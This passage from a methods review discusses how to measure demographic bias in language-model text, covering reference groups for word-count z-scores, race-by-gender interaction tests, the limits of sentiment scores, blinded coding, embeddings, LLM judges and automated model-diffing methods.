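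Johfre and Freese object to always measuring other groups against White people or men, partly because it can make those groups seem normal and everyone else a deviation. They cite an experiment in which the sentence "girls are as good as boys at math" increased stereotyping because it presents boys as the standard. A column in a statistical table could plausibly have a similar effect, but the experiment tested only a sentence in ordinary prose.

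Their practical objection is stronger. A table with one reference group makes it hard to compare the other groups with each other. Suppose a paper publishes only the White column of the first table, with log-odds ratios and standard errors. A reader can subtract the log-odds ratios for Black and Hispanic students to get −0.18. But combining the two published standard errors as if they were independent gives 0.105 and a z-score of −1.74, which does not pass the cutoff. The White count plays no part in this comparison, so the correct standard error is 0.078 and the z-score is −2.34. The reader needs the original counts to calculate these values.

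Johfre and Freese give an example from the General Social Survey, in which Americans rated their own social position from 1 to 10. Black respondents rated themselves 0.38 points higher than Latinx respondents, a statistically significant difference. The difference between Black respondents and the average for all respondents was 0.005 points and not significant. The same answers can therefore give readers very different impressions, depending on which comparison is reported.

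Using a named group, such as White, as the reference also hides treatment that all the named groups share. If every racial label raises "perspective" from 100 to 300 uses per 100,000 tokens, every comparison between named groups gives a z-score of zero. Against the baseline, each group would score about 9.5. This shared effect may be the most important result in the study for someone deciding whether to give a writing tool students' race at all.

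An explicit White label is also an odd substitute for the unmarked default, because writers so often leave White people's race unstated. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez give the example of two photo captions, one with just "a little girl" and the other with "an Asian girl". If the unusual label changes the model's output, that change affects every comparison that uses White students as the reference.

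*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the method more broadly, arguing that selecting and framing the comparison group can introduce the designer's preconceptions. This is true, but any comparison requires choosing a group, and publishing the word counts for every condition lets readers choose a different one.

The choice of reference group also matters when a study uses the number of marked words as a score. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* used White and male reference groups and found that male personas had relatively few marked words. The measure itself may explain some of this, because the male reference set would normally include descriptions of Black men, which would then be compared partly with themselves. But the study also measured how much the descriptions within each group varied in meaning, which needs no reference group, and male personas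 were among the most varied. The finding that models portray men less repetitively therefore doesn't depend on the reference group.

### What each comparison answers

| Comparison | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| With an unlabeled baseline | What does adding this label change? | The model may already assume a group, and any added sentence may have some effect |
| With one named group | Does the model treat these two groups differently? | It does not show which group's treatment changed |
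| Each group with the rest | What sets this group apart from the others in the study? | The answer depends on which other groups the study includes |
| Each group with the pool | How far is this group from the average? | The group's own texts are part of the average |
| All pairs | Which groups differ from each other? | The number of tests grows quickly |
| Joint model | How much does each attribute matter when the others stay the same? | It misses combined effects unless the researcher adds them |

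Comparing named groups directly gives the best evidence of unequal treatment, and the baseline shows where the difference came from. Most studies should therefore include both, with White as one of the named groups.

The baseline prompt must match the others in everything except the demographic label. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) had four models rate emotional reactions to news headlines, with no persona or as one of 12 personas. The prompt without a persona included "Imagine you are capable of emotions", but the persona prompts did not. The researchers therefore use the results without a persona only as a description, since any difference could come from the persona or from that sentence.

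Generating more text for the baseline also helps, because an unusual baseline sample would distort every comparison with it. For a fixed total amount of text, the most efficient baseline is about √*k* times the size of each labeled condition, where *k* is the number of labels. With four labels, that is about twice the size.

Comparing each group with the rest avoids singling out one group as the norm. *Who Gets Which Message?* compares the vocabulary of each of its four age bands with that of the other three combined. In the "evidence" example, this method gives z-scores of 3.05 for White students, −3.48 for Black students and 0.44 for Hispanic students when the baseline is left out. But the result for Hispanic students depends on which other groups are in the study. Without the White condition, they would be compared only with Black students, and the same 360 uses would give a z-score of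 2.34.

Monroe and colleagues provide a formula for comparing a group with the pool of all groups, including itself. Including the group in the pool makes differences look smaller, especially for a large group, which has more influence on the average. In the survey of social position, White respondents were 0.10 points above the overall average but 0.28 points above everyone else. *Binary contrasts for unordered polytomous regressors* (Freese and Johfre, 2022) presents comparing a group with the rest as another alternative to using a single reference category.

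Comparing against the pool also creates a statistical problem, because the variance formula treats the group and the pool as independent even though the group's words count in both. Monroe and colleagues leave out the correction for this overlap because they expect it to be close to zero, but it matters when there are few groups. With three groups of equal size and no real differences, leaving it out shrinks z-scores by about 30 percent, compared with about 6 percent for 15 groups. In the example, the z-score for White students is 2.12 against the pool and 3.05 against the rest.

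Testing every pair of groups gives the most complete picture, but 15 groups make 105 pairs, so a vocabulary of 4,000 words would require 420,000 tests. One way to reduce the number of tests is to check first whether a word's rate varies among the groups at all, and then compare pairs only for the words that pass. *Who Gets Which Message?* takes this approach to the formality of its messages. For emotions, it compares only the youngest and oldest readers, which would miss any pattern specific to middle-aged readers.

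A joint model estimates the effects of several attributes at once. AlDahoul and colleagues fitted a regression with race, gender and age, using White, male and 25 years old as the references. The coefficient for Black compares Black and White personas while holding gender and age constant. Of the 84 statistically significant Black-White comparisons, 82 showed more negative emotions for Black personas. For word counts, Monroe and colleagues point to multinomial and Poisson regression, which can handle more than two groups.

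The choice of reference does not change what an ordinary regression estimates, so a researcher can fit the model once and calculate any comparison from it. Johfre and Freese suggest that the control group is the best reference for an experiment, which supports using the unlabeled baseline. Where no category is a natural reference, they recommend choosing one that makes the other coefficients positive. That advice works for a single outcome but not for a word list, because the group with the lowest rate differs from word to word.

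If the z-score's prior comes from pooling the two conditions being compared, changing the reference group also changes the prior, so a word's score can change for two reasons. Estimating the prior from the same background text for every comparison keeps it fixed.

### Words specific to a combination of race and gender

Models may describe Black women in ways that do not just combine how they describe Black people and how they describe women. To find words that reflect this, Cheng and colleagues kept those with z-scores above 1.96 in two comparisons, one with descriptions of White people and one with descriptions of men.

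This rule finds words that are common in descriptions of Black women, but it does not show that the combination of race and gender is responsible. GPT-4's lists for Black, Asian, Middle Eastern and Latina women all include "her", which reflects gender alone. The word obviously passes the test against men, and it easily passes the test against White people because two-thirds of those descriptions are of men or nonbinary people.

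The next table illustrates the problem with invented counts for four words, where each condition has 100,000 tokens. The White reference combines White men and women, and the male reference combines White and Black men.

| Word | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | z-score against White | z-score against men | Interaction z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "graceful" | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
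| "proud" | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| "resilient" | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| "determined" | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −3.5 |

All four words pass the rule, but only "resilient" is more common for Black women than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. "Graceful" depends only on gender. The frequency of "proud" doubles with the Black label and doubles again with the female label, so its frequency for Black women exactly matches the prediction. The frequency of "determined" triples with either label but rises no further with both, so the word is less common for Black women than predicted.

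The last column tests for an interaction, which means that the effect of one label depends on the other. Let *L* be the logarithm of a word's odds in a condition. The interaction contrast is:

[*L*(Black women) − *L*(White women)] − [*L*(Black men) − *L*(White men)]

The contrast compares the effect of the Black label among women with its effect among men. A value of zero means that the label multiplies the word's odds by the same amount for both. Without a prior, the variance is approximately the sum of 1/*y* over the four counts. For "resilient", the contrast is ln(80/20) − ln(20/20) = 1.39, the standard error is 0.40 and the z-score is 3.4.

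The same calculation can be done for human writing, using the figures from news text. The label "Asian" was about 2.8 times as common before "woman" as before "man", while "white" was slightly less common before "woman". Dividing the ratio for "Asian" by the ratio for "white" gives about 3.1. The same calculation for "Black" gives only about 1.4. Journalists therefore mention that a woman is Asian much more often than any general tendency to mention women's race would explain.

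Cheng and colleagues found "resilient" and "resilience" mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of color, which suggests an interaction, but they did not test for one. Other researchers could calculate it from the generated descriptions they published. With five racial groups and three genders, each word has eight independent interaction contrasts, so it would be sensible to choose a few words in advance. AlDahoul and colleagues also crossed race with gender but left interactions out of their model, so their results cannot show whether the gap between Black and White personas is larger for women than for men.

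Whether an interaction appears also depends on how the researcher measures a difference. "Proud" shows no interaction on the log-odds scale because the Black label doubles its use among both men and women. But in plain counts, the label adds 20 uses among men and 40 among women. The log-odds scale suits a question about proportional change, while the plain difference is closer to what readers would notice.

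Interactions are also harder to detect. The standard error of an interaction contrast is about twice that of the effect of race averaged over men and women, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as much text. A study may have enough descriptions to show that a model portrays Black and White people differently, but too few to show that it portrays Black women distinctively.

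## What word counts can and cannot show about meaning and tone

A z-score does not show what a word means in the generated text, whichever group the researcher compares against. Monroe and colleagues collected puzzling results from earlier studies of political text: "motorway" as a British Labour Party word, "meth" as the most Republican word in Congress, and "pornographie" as the word that best defined the German left. They want word lists to have semantic validity, meaning the words capture the concept the researcher claims to measure.

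### What counting single words discards

The invented comments in each pair below use the same words, or nearly the same, but mean different things.

| What the count discards | First comment | Second comment |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Support your claim. | I support your claim. |
| Negation | This is clear, not vague. | This is vague, not clear. |
| Target of the judgment | The article is weak, but your reply is strong. | The article is strong, but your reply is weak. |
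| Word order | Put your claim before the evidence. | Put the evidence before your claim. |
| Implication | You can even finish this today. | Even you can finish this today. |

In the first pair, "support" is a request for evidence in one comment and a statement of agreement in the other. In the last pair, moving "even" turns encouragement into an insult. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example of the problem with word order, in which traditional similarity measures can treat "The cat chases the dog" and "The dog chases the cat" as almost the same sentence.

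The opposite error is also possible, because different words can give the same advice. "Add a counterargument" and "Explain what someone who disagrees would think" ask for the same revision. If a model used the first wording for one group and the second for another, "counterargument" would be listed as a distinguishing word even though both groups got the same help. This could explain some of the differences in feedback for students with a learning disability, since plainer wording would lower the counts of words such as "reasoning" and "analysis".

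### The composition effect

Added text lowers a word's share of a comment even when the advice stays the same (as in the discussion of text length). The next table uses invented comments to compare this case with two others.

| Version | Words | Uses of "evidence" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 5 | 5.0% |
| 50 words of praise added | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| Praise replaces some of the advice | 100 | 3 | 3.0% |
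| Shorter comment with less advice | 60 | 3 | 5.0% |

With 600 comments per condition, the added praise alone would give "evidence" a z-score of about −16 when calculated without a prior. No significance test can correct this, because the difference in shares is real. The last version has the opposite problem, because the student lost two of the five mentions but the share didn't change.

Adding praise to feedback lowers every other word's share of the text by about the same proportion, so researchers can look for that pattern. In the feedback that Tan and colleagues collected, "evidence", "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were all less common for Black students than for White students, while "great" and "excellent" were more common. Added praise alone could produce those differences. In the feedback for English learners, "spelling" was more common and "evidence" less common, which added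 advice about spelling could explain but added praise alone could not.

The concentration measure is also a share of words, so it has the same weakness. If a 100-word comment uses "great" twice and the model deletes 50 words of criticism, the share of "great" doubles without any new praise. Tan and colleagues conclude that several groups received both more praise and less constructive criticism, but a single change could produce both results when they are measured as shares. Reporting uses per essay alongside the share would help show whether praise and criticism both changed.

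### Tone in small words

The suggested revision is the same in "You should add evidence", "You might add evidence" and "Let's add evidence". The first is an instruction, the second leaves the decision to the student, and the third makes the revision a joint task. Deleting "you", "should", "might" and "let's" as stopwords would reduce all three comments to "add evidence".

Tan and colleagues sorted the distinguishing words by whether they concerned the content of the comment, the evaluation of the writing or the way the comment addressed the student. Much of their evidence about how comments addressed students comes from small words. "Should" topped the low-achievement list, while "might" was more common in comments for high achievers, and "we", "you", "I" and "our" were more common in comments for girls.

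These words must not have been on the list of stopwords that the paper reports removing, but the description of the method does not name that list. Many standard lists include pronouns and "should", so a researcher who repeated the study with one of them could lose most of the evidence that the models addressed girls more personally.

Monroe and colleagues argue that researchers who delete stopwords misdiagnose the problem, which is that these words are frequent, and that the z-score already accounts for frequency. Besides "her", a stopword list could remove "their", which may matter in the abortion debate in a phrase such as "women and their doctors". They cite a textbook that describes practice moving from lists of 200 to 300 stopwords to lists of 7 to 12, and then to no list.

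Small words can still be hard to interpret when they are kept in the analysis. In feedback on the essays about community service, a comment such as "You argue that everyone should volunteer" adds to the count of "should" but is not an instruction to the student.

### Why sentiment scores do not settle whether treatment is fair

A sentiment score places a text on a scale from negative to positive, using a list of rated words or a trained classifier. "Wonderful essay, I love your passion!" would score higher than "Your second paragraph needs a source", but the second is more useful. If a model gave the first comment to girls and the second to boys, the scores would suggest that it favored girls. The persona descriptions showed that text can be strongly positive and still stereotype people.

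Similar scores are not good evidence of equal treatment either. Xu, Wang and colleagues tested whether different methods could be used to tell if two sets of ten answers came from the same persona. GPT-4o had written the answers to 82 questions for contrasting personas, such as a woman who had just graduated and a man with more than ten years of work experience. A measure of sentiment and a measure of regard for social groups were each correct 50 percent of the time, and another sentiment measure was correct 61 percent of the time.

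A toxicity score was almost always zero but was still right 51 percent of the time, so a method that always gave the same answer would probably be right about 50 percent of the time. BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, reached 67 percent. The personas differed in career stage as well as gender, so the sentiment measures missed differences that were probably much larger than those a single demographic label would cause.

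When sentiment or politeness differs, the researcher still has to show that one version is worse. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama on requests for career advice. Both models were equally likely to answer for every identity, but the sentiment, politeness and hedging of their answers differed across identities. More hedging could make the advice less useful, or it could describe an uncertain job market more honestly. To decide which, the researcher needs a standard for what good career advice contains.

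A more positive text can be less accurate. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, had three small open models summarize interviews in which 154 Americans described their lives. The summaries made white men's stories more positive, as measured with a list of words rated for emotion. Three psychology researchers who read eight of the interviews in full repeatedly found that the models omitted or glossed over painful events, so the more positive wording may not be favorable treatment. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death.

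The psychologists' ratings also differed from an automatic score for warmth. The automatic score showed a relative increase in warmth for Black men in all three models' summaries, but the psychologists rated Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of Black interviewees as less warm than its summaries of white interviewees, by 2.25 to 2.75 on a four-point scale. The automatic score compared each summary with the original interview, so the two measures are not identical. Still, a researcher should check a tone score against human readers' ratings before using it to compare groups.

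### Reading the words in context

Reading the passages where a word occurs can resolve many of these ambiguities, as long as the researcher does not choose the passages to fit an interpretation. A sound procedure is:

1. For each word, draw about 50 occurrences per condition at random, with no more than one from each text.
2. Hide the condition by masking labels and names, and mix the passages together.
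3. Write the categories before coding. For "evidence", they could be a request for more, praise for what is there, and a neutral mention.
4. Have at least two people code every passage separately, and report how often they agreed.
5. In a random sample of whole texts, count events such as criticisms, requests for evidence and items of praise.

Random sampling matters because a vivid passage can be rare. Tan and colleagues selected comments to illustrate each pattern, including one in which a model told a student to empower "young Black leaders". The example proves that a model wrote such a comment, but not how often this happens. If 30 of 50 random passages show a pattern, the researcher can estimate that about 60 percent of all uses do, give or take 14 percentage points.

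A coder who knows the condition may read "powerful" as condescending for a Black student and as ordinary praise for a White student, which is why the condition is hidden. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, where they used a language model to judge whether differences between ChatGPT's responses to users with different names reflected harmful stereotypes. When the judge was told which group each response was for, it flagged nearly any difference. The researchers therefore hid the groups and swapped the order of the responses. Some passages will still reveal the group to human coders, so it is useful to ask them to guess the condition and check how often they are right.

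Agreement between coders needs a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa does this as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The psychologists who rated the life-story summaries gave the same rating 58 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.44. When Subbiah and colleagues considered only whether each rating was positive or negative, agreement rose to 74 percent, but kappa rose only to 0.49. Kappa rose so little because raters agree by chance more often when there are fewer categories. Here, chance agreement rose from roughly 25 percent to 49 percent.

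Tan and colleagues coded their words together, discussing each one until they agreed. Discussion can produce a more careful interpretation, but it doesn't measure whether another team would reach the same one. Coding the words separately first and then discussing disagreements would provide both a careful interpretation and such a measure.

Counting events also solves the composition problem. Suppose feedback in the White condition averages 2.0 requests for evidence and 1.0 items of praise per essay. If the Black condition averages 2.0 requests and 3.0 items of praise, the model added praise and requested evidence just as often. If it averages 1.2 requests and 3.0 items of praise, the model also requested evidence less often. In both cases, the word "evidence" would make up a smaller share of the text than in the White condition.

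This requires coding only a sample of the responses. If the difference in the number of requests between an essay's two responses has a standard deviation of 1.5, coding both responses to 200 essays would estimate the average difference to within about 0.2.

### Phrases, embeddings and claims

The simplest way to capture more meaning is to count phrases. The score that Monroe and colleagues developed works for phrases with the same formula. Counting two-word phrases separates "not convincing" from "very convincing", though it would miss the negation in "I'm not sure this is convincing". Phrases are also rarer and far more numerous than single words, so the researcher has less evidence about each one and has to run more tests.

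*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tracks changes in five-word sequences as well as single words, and groups the uses of a word by context. In essay feedback, such grouping could separate comments that ask a student to "support" a claim from those that use the word to express agreement.

Text embeddings can detect that two texts have similar meanings even when they share few words. Xu, Wang and colleagues compared several methods with human judgments in 383 cases. People read a reference response and two others, then decided which of the two was closer to the reference in meaning, or whether they were equally close. Word counts matched the human decision 61 percent of the time, and four embedding methods matched it 69 to 77 percent of the time. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers discarded cases where the annotators could not reach a consensus.

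Their own method, FiSCo, reached 80 percent. It uses a language model to split each of two responses into separate claims and check whether the other response supports each one. The similarity of the two responses is the share of supported claims. To compare groups, FiSCo tests whether responses for different groups are less similar than responses for the same group. It found significant gender differences on 32 percent of questions for Llama 3 8B and on 5 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet, which is about the rate expected by chance at the usual cutoff.

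FiSCo is better suited to comparing content than tone. "You should add a source" and "You might want to add a source" make nearly the same claim, so the method could rate them as equivalent. In its standard setting, FiSCo also gives a claim zero points whether the other response contradicts it or omits it. A low similarity score therefore does not show whether one group got opposite advice or just less advice.

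Embedding models can have biases of their own. Subbiah and colleagues found that word overlap between the interviews and their summaries was about the same for every demographic group. But a similarity score from an embedding model was lower for some groups, including Black men in Qwen 2.5 7B's summaries. The researchers suggest that language models interpret mainstream white English better than African American English. That is plausible, but the embedding model could have the same weakness and underrate some accurate summaries.

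### Language models as judges

A language model can read two responses and judge whether they differ in a specified way. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) summarizes a study of users' names in which GPT-4o did this for a very large number of real requests, which let the researchers study private conversations without reading them. The study found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1 percent of cases overall, and open-ended tasks such as "Write a story" produced them most often. It also found occasional differences in tone, complexity and detail.

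The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human raters more than 90 percent of the time on gender stereotypes, but less often on racial and ethnic ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may do better, but a researcher would have to test them on the same kind of text.

GPT-4o, acting as the judge, flagged fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender. ChatGPT may have produced fewer of them, or, given the lower agreement on race, the judge may have missed more. OpenAI acknowledges that both the judge's accuracy and the definition of a harmful stereotype need more work.

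The order of the answer options can also affect a model's rating. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked models to rate emotional reactions to headlines, they presented the three options in all six possible orders and kept a rating only if at least four orders produced it. The same precaution would work for a judge of tone. However, their study measured the emotion a model selected for a persona, not the tone of text the model writes for a user.

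### Automated descriptions of differences

Some newer methods describe the differences in a sentence, such as "Responses in the first set give more direct instructions," instead of producing a word list. In one version, a language model reads samples from both sets and proposes the differences.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of each description. One model typically reads 20 pairs of responses and describes how they differ. A second model then scores how well the description fits each new response, without being told which set it came from. The researchers keep only descriptions that pass a significance test corrected for multiple testing.

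An experiment with 36 planted personas used prompts about 35 other topics for each one. Nearly every topic produced a description that passed the test. In every run, at least one description correctly identified the persona, but on average only about 65 percent of the topics produced one that did. The other descriptions usually named a related but less specific trait. A description that passes therefore separates the two sets, but it may not be the best explanation of the difference.

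Other methods use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) runs the texts through a "reader" model and compares how many texts in each set activate each feature. This is like counting how many texts contain each word, but with about 61,500 labeled concepts instead of a vocabulary.

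The top features matched the known differences with an average score of 0.75 for film descriptions of different genres and 0.80 for answers in different tones, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. The method cost between an eighth and a half as much as having language models propose the differences.

The feature labels come from a language model and can be misleading. For answers written in an organized tone, one of the top features had the label "Q/A transition points in educational content". A researcher who took that label literally would report a difference in subject instead of tone.

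*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model method with an autoencoder and found similar accuracy. Jiang and colleagues had found larger differences with the autoencoder, but Kempf and colleagues used an improved language-model method. The language-model method tended to describe broad behavior, while the autoencoder picked out particular words and symbols.

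Neither approach found a planted assumption that the user was female. The researchers had given the altered and original models the same 1,000 real user prompts, few of which gave the altered model a chance to reveal the assumption. Word counts would probably have failed too, because no method that uses only the output can find a difference that does not appear there. The prompts need to give the model a chance to treat people differently.

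Automated descriptions can also pick up the wrong difference. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, give the example of language about national parks, which predicts a US politician's party because some states have more public land than others. They tested several methods on two sets of summaries of bills in Congress, planting some differences within social policy topics and others elsewhere. The methods had to recover the differences within social policy, and scored 1 if their descriptions picked out exactly the right texts.

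| Method | Social policy as common as other topics in both sets | Social policy rare in one set |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads samples | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Language model that also receives the relevant topics | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder features, all topics together | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Autoencoder features, compared within topics | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.25 | 0.23 |

When social policy was rare in one set, the language models did worse than a random choice of features. Comparing texts within each topic prevented the drop in accuracy, but this method assumes that a difference goes in the same direction in every topic. When the direction reversed, the method needed interaction terms.

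Matched designs avoid the problem in the national parks example because both conditions use the same essays. But a difference can still appear in only one assignment, or run in opposite directions in two, and pooling the feedback could then hide it. Calculating z-scores separately for each assignment would help reveal it.

### When word counts are the better choice

Word counts are the better choice when the research question is about the words themselves. For example, a researcher can count "should" to find out whether a model uses it more often with low achievers, while a claim-based comparison could discard that difference.

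Word counts are also easier to check than a language model judge's ratings. Anyone with the texts and the same rules for splitting them into words will get the same counts, but the ratings can change with the judge's prompt, its version or the order of the responses. Subbiah and colleagues preferred measures of wording and general-purpose embeddings partly because they did not want one language model's biases to compound another's. Their agreement to protect the interviewees' privacy also ruled out commercial models that run on a company's servers, while a word count can run on any computer.

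Simple counts can also help check the results of more elaborate methods. In the comparison by Kempf and colleagues, both approaches suggested that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The researchers confirmed this by counting table markup, which appeared in 13.9 percent of the preview's responses and 0.7 percent of the stable version's. For another pair of models, the language-model method suggested that one wrote much shorter responses, and the measured lengths averaged 68 and 496 tokens.
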